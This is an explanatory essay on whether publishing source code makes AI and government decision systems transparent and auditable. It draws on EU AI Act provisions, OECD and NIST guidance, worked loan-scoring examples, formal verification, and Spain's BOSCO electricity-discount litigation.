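# Transparency and auditability in AI governance: is published source code enough?

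## What do AI governance frameworks mean by transparency and auditability?

Laws, technical standards and policy principles require artificial intelligence systems to be transparent and auditable so that people outside the organisation running a system can find out what it does and check it. Transparency means that information about a system is available to a given audience, such as the public or a regulator. Auditability means that a system and its records allow someone other than its operator to test claims about it against evidence. Some developers and governments have responded by publishing source code, the human-readable instructions from which programmers build software. How much people can learn from the code depends on the kind of system, who is reading and what they want to verify.

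The main frameworks differ in legal force. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are a recommendation to governments and to those who build or run AI. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for which organisations can seek certification. None of the four makes publishing source code a general condition of compliance.

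### The parts of a deployed system

Take a bank that uses software to decide on personal loans. The bank and its numbers are invented, but the parts are typical of a deployed system, meaning whatever combination of code, settings and machinery actually serves customers at a given time. The source code sets out the steps: read the application, look up the credit history, estimate the risk of default, compare the estimate with a limit. In a simple model the estimate is

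p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

p is the estimated probability of default, and the x's are facts about the applicant. The w's and b are the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights are usually stored in a separate file, so a reader of the code sees the formula but not their values.

Suppose the applicant spends 0.45 of her income on debt (x₁), has missed two payments (x₂) and has held her job for three years (x₃). With b = −3 and weights of 2, 0.6 and −0.1, z is −1.2 and p is about 23%. The bank's configuration, the settings it supplies when the program runs, includes a limit of 20%, so the program refuses the loan. With the same source code, the program would have approved the loan if the limit had been 25%, or if the weight on missed payments had been 0.4, which would have lowered p to about 17%.

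The training data are the records of past loans from which the training procedure derived the weights. The model does not use these records when assessing a new application, but they are the reason a missed payment counts for 0.6 rather than 0.4. If the bank seldom lent to people with irregular incomes, the weights applied to them are based on few cases.

Many systems now also include a language model, which might, for example, read the applicant's bank statements and count the missed payments. Its operator gives it a system prompt, a set of standing text instructions that precede the user's input. If the prompt treats every late payment as missed, the model counts two missed payments. Changing the prompt to ignore delays of under a week might reduce the count to one, and p would fall to about 14%. The language model also has weights, typically billions of them, and nobody can trace their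 effect by hand as one can with three.

Infrastructure covers the servers, databases and outside services that all this runs on. A query to the credit bureau may time out, and the program may use a default value instead. One server may still hold last month's weights, so two identical applicants could get different answers on the same afternoon. Human procedures also affect decisions. A loan officer may be able to overturn a refusal, and it matters a lot whether the officer reads the file or confirms the score in ten seconds.

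Publishing the source code comes close to publishing the decision rule when a system uses hand-written rules with its limits fixed in the code, but if the system is a trained model, the code leaves out most of what decided this applicant's case.

### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Algorithmic transparency has no universally accepted definition, according to *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025), a post on the OECD's policy site. The post describes it as giving internal or external actors access to information for evaluation and accountability. The commentary in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* starts with disclosing that AI is in use, then extends transparency to helping people understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates in its setting. It treats explainability separately, as enabling the people affected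 by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) similarly lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

In the loan case, the bank is transparent if it publishes its formula and weights, at least to people who can read them. It gives an explanation if it tells the applicant that her two missed payments pushed her over the limit. Auditability requires a record of the data the program received about her, the weights it used and the limit that day, so that an outsider can recompute the 23% and compare it with what the bank did.

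A bank can have any one of these without the others. It could give an applicant a plausible but false explanation, and the applicant could not tell without access to the records. It could let an auditor rerun past decisions under a confidentiality agreement while publishing nothing. The OECD commentary warns that explainability may require limiting the variables to a set small enough for people to understand, which can reduce accuracy on complex problems.

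### Who the information is for

The refused applicant wants to know why she was refused and whether she has grounds to object. The bank, if it bought the system from a software firm, needs to know how well the score predicts default and for which customers it predicts badly. An auditor needs evidence to test the firm's claims. A regulator needs the same evidence and the power to demand it. The wider public, in practice mostly journalists, researchers and campaigners, may care less about any one refusal than about whether the bank's lending treats some groups worse overall.

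Kemper and Kolkman (2019) built their argument in *Transparent to whom?* on this variety. They observed that an organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience does not understand the material. They concluded that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people with the expertise and the will to examine a model and contest it.

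Kemper and Kolkman draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight cases of model use in government and the analytics industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions, which its developers released as open source so that anyone could explore it. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results, as if the label "open-source" were itself a reason for trust. In another case, a developer of Pensim2, a government simulation model, knew how the spreadsheets applied each parameter but had "no idea" how anyone had derived the parameters. The US Congressional Budget Office, which had reviewed Pensim2 from outside, was well placed to do so because it used the same type of model, but Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question that type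 of model.

The 2050 Calculator is good evidence that published code can go unread. It is weaker evidence that openness reduces scrutiny, because that claim rests on the developers' impressions rather than a count of challenges before and after release. None of this is an argument against publication, since a model may need only a few competent readers, and they cannot start without the material. But the fact that anyone can look at a model does not show that someone has checked it.

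A second dispute is about the public's place among these audiences. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on government use of AI, contrasts two kinds of disclosure. Regulators can compel firms to hand over information, which supports expert oversight. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 instead opens government records to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions, because its purpose is democratic control. According to the essay, efforts at algorithmic transparency have moved away from disclosing source code and data and towards broader ideas of accountability and a right to an explanation. This approach appeals in part because a vendor can explain an individual outcome without giving up trade secrets. The essay argues that it turns accountability into a matter of individual rights. An explanation may settle one person's complaint and still leave the community with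 no say in whether an agency should use the system. This argument and Kemper and Kolkman's worry about unread code can both be right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its heaviest documentation duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit assessment. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

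Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The readers named in the European Commission's text of *Article 11* are national authorities and "notified bodies" (the organisations that member states designate to assess whether products conform to EU rules), not the public. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

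The minimum contents are in the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*. Source code does not appear in the list, though regulators can obtain it under *Article 74* as a last resort. Set against the parts of the loan system, the nearest items are these:

| Part of the system | Nearest items in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Source code | General logic of the system and its algorithms, software architecture, software versions; no copy of the code |
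| Weights | Relevance of the different parameters, what the system optimises for; no copy of the weights |
| Training data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data sets |
| Configuration | Main classification choices and design assumptions; no separate item for run-time settings |
| System prompt | How the provider used, integrated or modified other firms' pre-trained tools; no separate item for prompts |
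| Infrastructure | Hardware, computing resources, links to other systems, cybersecurity measures |
| Human procedures | Human oversight measures, technical aids to interpreting outputs |

The annex also requires information that reading the code would not reveal. The provider must include its testing procedures, its measures of accuracy and potentially discriminatory impact, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. It must also describe how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on, and how it will monitor performance after release. For a regulator asking whether the loan model disadvantages some applicants, these items are more useful than the source code, though they are still the provider's own account. A bank may also choose its own limit after buying the system, so a complete Annex IV file could lack the 20% limit that decided the case.

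Logs partly fill that gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The purposes are to identify when the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to support monitoring after release, and to support monitoring by the deployer. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a provider could plausibly comply with logs that contain too little detail for an outsider to rerun the applicant's score. Whether the refusal is auditable would then depend on what the firm and the bank chose to keep.

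The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers, such as banks, instructions for use that they can understand. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the computing resources and maintenance it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for specific groups and the input data it expects. They must describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Source code is again not required, so a bank could lawfully use a scoring system without seeing the program.

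The applicant receives none of these documents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain from the deployer, here the bank, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for this right. It complains that people who cannot see why an obscure algorithm refused them credit or insurance cannot challenge an error.

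Article 50 requires simpler notices, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who must tell whom:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also put machine-readable marks on the output.
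- Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the bank takes applications through a chatbot, the applicant must be told that she is talking to a machine. The scoring model behind the chatbot requires no such notice, because the duty doesn't cover systems that run only in the background. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, but the EU has since postponed that requirement.

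### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, introduced the postponement when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems had been due on 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amended text moves them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit, employment and education (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission justified its proposal by citing delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies and a lack of harmonised standards.

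Articles 11 to 13 therefore do not bind any provider yet, and they may never bind some systems already in use. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and the provision does not specify whether retraining a model on newer loans would count. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

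Article 50 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and serve as a base for many systems, have applied since 2 August 2025 and are somewhat lighter for open-source models. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in that chapter. A refused applicant may therefore find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

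### The OECD, NIST and ISO frameworks

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) includes a transparency principle, under which everyone who plays an active part in developing or running AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". Some of this information should give the general public a basic understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do. Some should enable people affected by an output to understand it, where that is feasible and useful, and to challenge it if it harms them. Traceability, the ability to follow how a result came about, falls under a separate principle on accountability.

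The principle does not mention source code, but the OECD commentary says that transparency does not generally extend to disclosing it or sharing proprietary datasets. The reasons given are that such material may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome, and that it may be a trade secret. The first reason fits the loan applicant but is much less convincing for an auditor or a specialist journalist, whose work may consist of reading such material.

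NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page (2025) describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. The framework dates from January 2023, and NIST is revising it. Its users, the organisations that design, deploy or evaluate AI, decide what to release and to whom, and they can follow the framework without publishing code. Guidance on one of its transparency measures, reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, treats transparency as insight into how a system is working, and counts affected people's ability to seek redress as one way to achieve it.

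ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. The controls in its annex cover technical documentation, event logs and information for users and other interested parties, but none requires the organisation to publish code. Certification bodies examine internal records and issue a certificate if the management system meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that a software firm has a procedure for documenting its models, but it does not verify the weights or the limit that led a model to refuse a particular request.

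## What can an expert learn from reading source code?

A skilled programmer who has the complete source code of a lending system may still be unable to tell which applicants it will refuse. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) used this difficulty to challenge the view, which they called dominant in the legal literature, that transparency would solve the problems of automated decisions. They argued that disclosing source code is often not enough to show that a decision process is fair, because code is hard to analyse and omits much of what determines a decision. They also argued that disclosure is often unnecessary, because an operator can design a system so that outsiders can verify certain facts about it while the code stays secret. The strength of the argument depends largely on whether programmers wrote the decision rule or a model learned it.

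### Reading code and running it

Programmers distinguish between static analysis (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing (running it and examining the results). According to Kroll and colleagues, static analysis can establish what data a program takes in, what kind of output it produces and which technologies it relies on. It can also show where the program treats some inputs differently from others. Suppose an expert finds that a lending program compares the applicant's age with 18 and uses it nowhere else. A tester then needs to try only a few ages on either side of 18 to infer the results for the rest. Without the code, the tester would have to try every age to be sure that the program had no special case for, say, 47-year-olds. Kroll and colleagues consider testing with access to the code better than testing without it, so their objection is to relying on code alone.

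The same code can behave differently on two machines. Most programs use libraries (packages of ready-made code), and a new version of a library can change what a line does. Many programs start their random number generators from the time of day, so a sample drawn at noon differs from one drawn a minute later. Some machine learning systems update their rule after every case, so a published copy of the rule is out of date as soon as it appears.

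Lotteries are even harder to audit by reading code. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the State Department allocates visas at random. Even if the lottery code were correct and fully public, an official could run it repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, and the resulting list would look like any other. All of this assumes that the published code is the code in use, which nobody can confirm by reading it.

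### One program, two weight files

Kroll and colleagues consider machine learning particularly ill-suited to code review, because the code reveals the learning method and not the rule that the method extracted from the data. A small example makes the gap visible. The invented bank of the previous section might use this program, which is complete and runs to ten lines of the Python language:

```
import json, math, sys
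w = json.load(open(sys.argv[1]))
a = json.load(open(sys.argv[2]))
z = w["base"]
z += w["debt_share"] * a["debt_share"]
z += w["missed_payments"] * a["missed_payments"]
z += w["years_in_job"] * a["years_in_job"]
z += w["home_moves"] * a["home_moves"]
p = 1 / (1 + math.exp(-z))
print("refuse" if p > 0.20 else "approve", round(p, 2))
```

The second line opens a weight file and the third opens the applicant's details. The remaining lines apply the bank's earlier formula, now with a fourth fact about the applicant, and the same 20% limit.

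An expert can learn from this code that the program uses four facts about each applicant: the share of income that goes on debt, the number of missed payments, the years in the current job and the number of home moves in the past five years. It does not use sex, ethnicity or address. Two applicants with the same four facts get the same answer, provided the bank uses the same weight file for both. But the expert cannot tell from the code how much moving home matters.

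Suppose the bank trained weight file A on older loans and weight file B on recent ones. The first applicant spends 30% of his income on debt, has missed one payment, has held his job for two years and has moved four times. The second spends the same share of her income on debt and has held her job for just as long, but she has missed three payments and has never moved.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
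| Base | −3 | −3.2 |
| Weight on debt share | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weight on missed payments | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weight on years in job | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weight on home moves | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| First applicant | z = −1.8, p = 14%, approve | z = −0.65, p = 34%, refuse |
| Second applicant | z = −0.8, p = 31%, refuse | z = −1.45, p = 19%, approve |

For the first applicant, file A gives −3 + 2(0.30) + 0.6(1) − 0.1(2) + 0.05(4) = −1.8. File B gives −3.2 + 1.5(0.30) + 0.5(1) − 0.1(2) + 0.45(4) = −0.65. Switching files reverses both decisions, even though the code stays the same. File B also heavily penalizes people who move often, who probably include many renters and young workers. A regulator would want to know about this penalty but could not learn of it from the code.

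In a case this small, the bank could supply the missing information by publishing five numbers. X, the social network, published code for its feed without the trained weights. For a large language model, even publishing the weights would not be enough, because an expert could use them to run the model but could not work out a rule by reading them.

In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the researcher danah boyd (2016) discussed Facebook's News Feed, which chooses posts for a user by comparing that person's data with everyone else's. In boyd's view, someone who obtained the algorithm without the data would know nothing, and handing over the data would violate users' privacy.

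An expert can learn what a model is trained to predict by reading its training code, because the code has to specify this. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines an employer whose system defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. An expert could find the definition in the training code without access to the model's weights.

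Other choices of target look harmless in the code, and the problem shows up when someone examines the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius also describes a British medical school whose admissions program, in the 1980s, learned from the decisions of earlier selectors. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so.

### When the code contains the whole rule

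Much government software involves no learning. An invented program for heating grants might decide like this:

```
limit = 18000 + 3000 * children
if savings >= 6000 or income > limit:
    decision = "refuse"
else:
    decision = "pay"
```

A family with two children, an income of £23,500 and savings of £2,000 has an income limit of £24,000, so the program pays. Anyone who can follow the two conditions, on savings and income, can work out the result for any household. The program has no weight file and needs no data except the household's own.

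Suppose the regulation grants the payment to households with savings of "no more than £6,000". A household with exactly £6,000 is entitled to it, but the program rejects the claim. An expert could find the error in a minute by comparing the second line with the regulation. Someone who could only submit test cases might never find it, since it affects a single amount.

Rieke, Bogen and Robinson found in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (2018) that code review is most useful when reviewers have a precise question and a standard for judging the answer. For the grant program, the question is whom it pays and the standard is the regulation. Reviewers asked whether the bank's scoring program is fair have neither a precise question nor a standard until somebody defines fairness, and boyd observes that people disagree about whether it means giving everyone equal opportunity or correcting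 existing inequity.

Even a regulation can be an incomplete standard. Legislators often leave terms vague on purpose, as Kroll and colleagues point out, but a program has to be exact. If the regulation does not specify whether a lodger's rent counts as income, a programmer must decide. A reader of the code can see what the programmer decided, and lawyers can then argue about whether the decision was right.

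Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They question the common assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The assumption fails at a different step for each of the two programs. An expert who reads all the code of the scoring program still does not know how the bank treats people who move. The expert can learn how the grant program works from its code, but the household with £6,000 gets its money only if the agency corrects the code or an appeal body orders payment.

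### What no checker can decide for every program

Even if reading is slow and unreliable, no tool can replace it by reliably determining, for every program, whether that program has a given property, such as never lending to anyone under 18. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this is impossible even for a simpler property, namely whether a program will eventually finish (halt) or run forever.

To prove this, suppose someone had written a checker that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. A programmer could then build a second program, D, that takes a program's text as input and uses the checker to test whether that program would halt when run on its own text. D loops forever if the checker's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if the checker's answer is that D halts, and halts if the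 answer is that D loops forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

H. G. Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always tell whether a lending program ever approves anybody. For any program P and input x, someone could write a lending program that first runs P on x and then approves every applicant. This program approves applicants if P halts on x, and otherwise never reaches the approvals. A checker that always worked would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could examine every state of a particular machine, but there are far too many states for this to help.

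The theorems rule out a checker that is right about all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, the ten-line scoring program always finishes because it has no loops and runs each line once. A tool can also return "don't know" for difficult programs, and programmers can use restricted languages in which certain mistakes are impossible.

Computer scientists call a fact that holds for every input an invariant. One invariant of the scoring program with weight file A is that an extra missed payment always raises the estimated risk, because the weight of 0.6 is positive and p rises with z. This would be false if the weight were negative, so proving it requires the weight file as well as the code.

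*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a programmer's essay, recounts the history of proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof. People built them to come close to a machine for all mathematical reasoning, which proved impossible in its strongest form. Proof assistants have become central to proofs about software, and researchers had used such techniques to verify an entire operating system before Kroll and colleagues wrote their article.

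### Does anyone check public code?

The developers of the British energy model in Kemper and Kolkman's fieldwork found that few people opened its documentation. OpenSSL is a harder case to dismiss, because many of its users were experts. It is a free library that web servers use to encrypt connections. In 2011, a programming mistake entered its public code. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still live by sending a short message and stating its length. The server then sent back that many characters, without checking the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

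The flaw, later named Heartbleed, stayed there until 2014. boyd notes that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the library and that thousands of excellent computer scientists worked with it regularly. Kroll and colleagues add that the mistake passed the project's own review. The best commercial tools for finding this class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to recognise.

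Heartbleed is strong evidence that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone checks it, although one famous failure cannot show how often checks fail. Many of the thousands of people who boyd says worked with OpenSSL had probably never opened the file in question. Still, everyone agreed on what OpenSSL was supposed to do, an advantage that most AI systems lack.

Deliberate concealment makes faults even harder to find by reading code. Kroll and colleagues mention a contest in which programmers write code that does something wrong, such as miscounting votes, but passes visual inspection by their peers. They also cite Juniper's network security devices, in which unauthorised code created a vulnerability that went unnoticed for years despite expert review.

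In a 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software vulnerabilities, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. The code was public, but either nobody had found these flaws or nobody had fixed them.

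But the same figures also support publication, since openness allowed a company to search other people's programs on this scale. As such models spread, a shortage of human readers should matter less for finding security flaws, but it will matter about as much as before when people need to agree on what counts as a fault.

### Can outsiders verify a system without its code?

Kroll and colleagues give several reasons for keeping code secret. A tax authority that published the signs of fraud it looks for would help people evade detection. A lender's formula may be a trade secret, and explaining a decision may expose someone's private data. They propose instead to design systems for what they call procedural regularity, which means that the operator fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and applied the same rule to everyone.

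Cryptography can provide evidence of this without revealing the rule. The bank could publish a commitment to weight file A, which would keep the weights secret but make any later swap detectable. A zero-knowledge proof could then show an applicant that her refusal followed from the committed file and her own data, without revealing anything else.

This is better evidence than published code that the bank applied its usual rule to a particular applicant. But Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. The applicant who moved four times could receive a perfect proof that the bank applied file B to him and to everyone else, and never find out that he was refused because he had moved. The public could not debate whether frequent movers should find it harder to borrow unless somebody disclosed the weight given to moving, or at least its effect. The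 operator also has to cooperate, ideally from the design stage, because Kroll and colleagues consider tools added to a finished system much weaker. Outsiders examining an existing system may therefore have to rely on disclosure.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that operators can use fears of gaming and claims of trade secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They propose that operators first disclose facts that carry little risk, such as how often a system errs in each direction for each social group. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator could try to rebut. This supports Kroll and colleagues in one respect, since a regulator could detect a disparity in the bank's lending without reading the code. Cofone and Strandburg also consider technical opacity overstated, and think that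 even when a model is complex, regulators can ordinarily require operators to disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design parameters.

In a footnote, *Accountable Algorithms* treats the choice to use a system that nobody can interpret as a design decision, which weakens complexity as an excuse for operators. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, later argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), a book chapter, accuses transparency's critics of inconsistency for calling disclosure ineffective while also maintaining that corporate secrecy will keep the useful information from getting out.

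### Cheaper proofs and their limits

Formal verification, or proving mathematically that software has a stated property, was expensive and required specialists when Kroll and colleagues recommended it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the labor. In February 2026 the verification company Theorem reported translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language into another with about two person-days of human work. It estimated that doing this by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

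In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic moved on to verifying existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already ran on these libraries. Fuzz tests feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).

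Inputs of that size can take more than 2 to the power of 500 million forms, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs also apply to the compiled program, the instructions a processor executes, so they rule out errors introduced in translating the source code. They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the earlier fuzz tests had missed. Heartbleed was a memory error, so a proof of this kind would have ruled it out if one of the test programs had reached the faulty code.

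A proof holds only for the system its author modelled, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib, which found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software on which the verified program ran. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to specifying exactly what a program should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

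Many libraries have a specification. zlib has a published standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version conforms to it. Credit decisions have no equivalent, so there is no statement of correctness to prove. The bank trained a model because nobody could write down exactly which borrowers would default. Rice's theorem would not prevent a proof, since the scoring program performs a fixed number of steps and always finishes.

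Formal verification would still improve the scoring program. It would reveal that the program crashes if a typing error gives an applicant 8,000 years in the same job, because the number in the ninth line becomes too large for Python. The bank could fix this and prove that the program never crashes with either weight file. But the program would go on approving the applicant who moved four times when it used file A, and refusing him when it used file B. Similarly, a proof could guarantee that the software running a language model multiplies its weights correctly, even if the model misclassified a late payment on a bank statement as a missed one.

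## Does publishing government code let people check decisions about them?

In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. It applies rules that the government wrote and learns nothing from data, so its code should contain the whole decision rule. Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies, asked for the code in 2018. Spain's Supreme Court granted it access on 11 September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). By then Civio had already reported serious errors in BOSCO without reading any of the code.

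### How BOSCO decides

The Ministry for the Ecological Transition owns BOSCO, but households apply through their electricity supplier, which checks their documents and enters the details into the program. BOSCO then checks official records, including tax and social security data, and shows the supplier a line stating whether the applicant meets the requirements. Sometimes it reports that it could not carry out the check. The ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires the supplier to reject the application in that case too, and to pass on whatever reason the program returned.

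According to the court's summary of the rules, most households qualify only if their income is below a limit that depends on their size. The limit can be higher if, for example, a member is disabled or a victim of gender violence, or if a single parent heads the household. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension, qualify whatever their income. "Vulnerable" consumers get 35% off the energy charge, and "severely vulnerable" consumers, who have to meet a lower income limit, get 50% off.

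The subsidy dates from 2009. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the conditions and required existing recipients to register again by the end of 2018. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, close to 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved after this re-evaluation. The old scheme had 2.4 million, and an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. These figures do not measure BOSCO's errors, since many eligible people may never have applied and others may have lost the discount because the rules changed. But they explain why Civio listened to refused applicants who suspected a mistake.

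### Finding errors without the code

One of the complaints came from a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. By FSFE's account, her status entitled her to the discount even if she earned more than the limit, but BOSCO automatically rejected her. A single case proves little, because the supplier might have mistyped something or a pension record might have been out of date. Several similar refusals make a fault in the program more likely, although an outsider still cannot tell where the fault is.

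On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of the tests checking the program against it, the source code then in use, and any other document explaining how the program worked. The ministry did not reply. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which oversees freedom of information in Spain. In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code.

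Civio received two documents. As the Tribunal Supremo describes them, the "functional analysis" sets out what the program does and how, and the "test cases" list the situations an applicant might be in and the program's response to each. An outsider can look in the functional analysis for the branch that matches each legal condition. If the decree entitles a group to the discount and no branch approves it, the design is wrong, and every program that follows the design will refuse that group. The complaints show where to look first.

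Civio disclosed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, according to its page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In court, it cited two: BOSCO denied widows the discount, and it required consent from large families when the rules did not. The second error is easy to overlook because the program's answer might be correct for any family that signs, but a family that does not sign could lose a discount it is entitled to regardless of income.

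The specification was therefore enough to support a serious challenge. For a program of this kind, it may be the most useful document to request first, because it is shorter than the code and people who don't program can read it. But the court that first heard the case held in 2021 that the two documents showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly, and that Civio's allegation of errors was therefore unfounded.

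That reasoning is incomplete, because a specification describes the intended program and programmers can depart from it by accident. The specification can also be ambiguous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the income limit for a household is €12,000 and that the specification adds €4,000 for "a special circumstance". A single parent with a disabled child has two such circumstances and an income of €18,000. If the code adds the amount once, the limit is €16,000 and BOSCO refuses her. If it adds the amount for each circumstance, the limit is €20,000 and she qualifies. A test case with one circumstance gives the same result under both versions. Someone reading the code could see which version the programmers chose and compare it with the decree.

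The code would also show what BOSCO does when a record is missing, for example when an applicant earned too little to file a tax return. The program might treat her income as zero, or it might report that the check was impossible, which leads to a rejection under the ministerial order. The court in 2021 believed that applicants in this position were asked for more documents.

Complaints are also weak evidence because they come only from people who were refused and suspected a mistake. Anyone who received the discount in error had no reason to write to Civio. Civio also couldn't fill the gaps by running invented households through the program, since suppliers operate it. Access to the code would let people look for both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, though it would not reveal wrong entries in the tax or social security records.

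### Why the ministry and two courts refused

The ministry told the transparency council that source code was not "public information", because the law refers to contents and documents, not programs. It also cited national security, public security, personal data and its own intellectual property, since someone could copy the application. The council rejected the security objections because the ministry had barely argued them. It accepted intellectual property as a reason to withhold the code, but not the specification or the test results.

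Security came up again in court, in a report by the head of information technology at the Ministry of Industry, whose unit runs BOSCO, on what an attacker might do with the code. He was concerned about "zero-day" flaws, which nobody responsible for the software has yet discovered. An attacker who found one by reading the code could exploit it, and the ministry's defences could not recognise the attack. The attacker might then read or alter applicants' records, which include income, disability and whether someone is a victim of gender violence. He also mentioned that an attacker might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosure objectively makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

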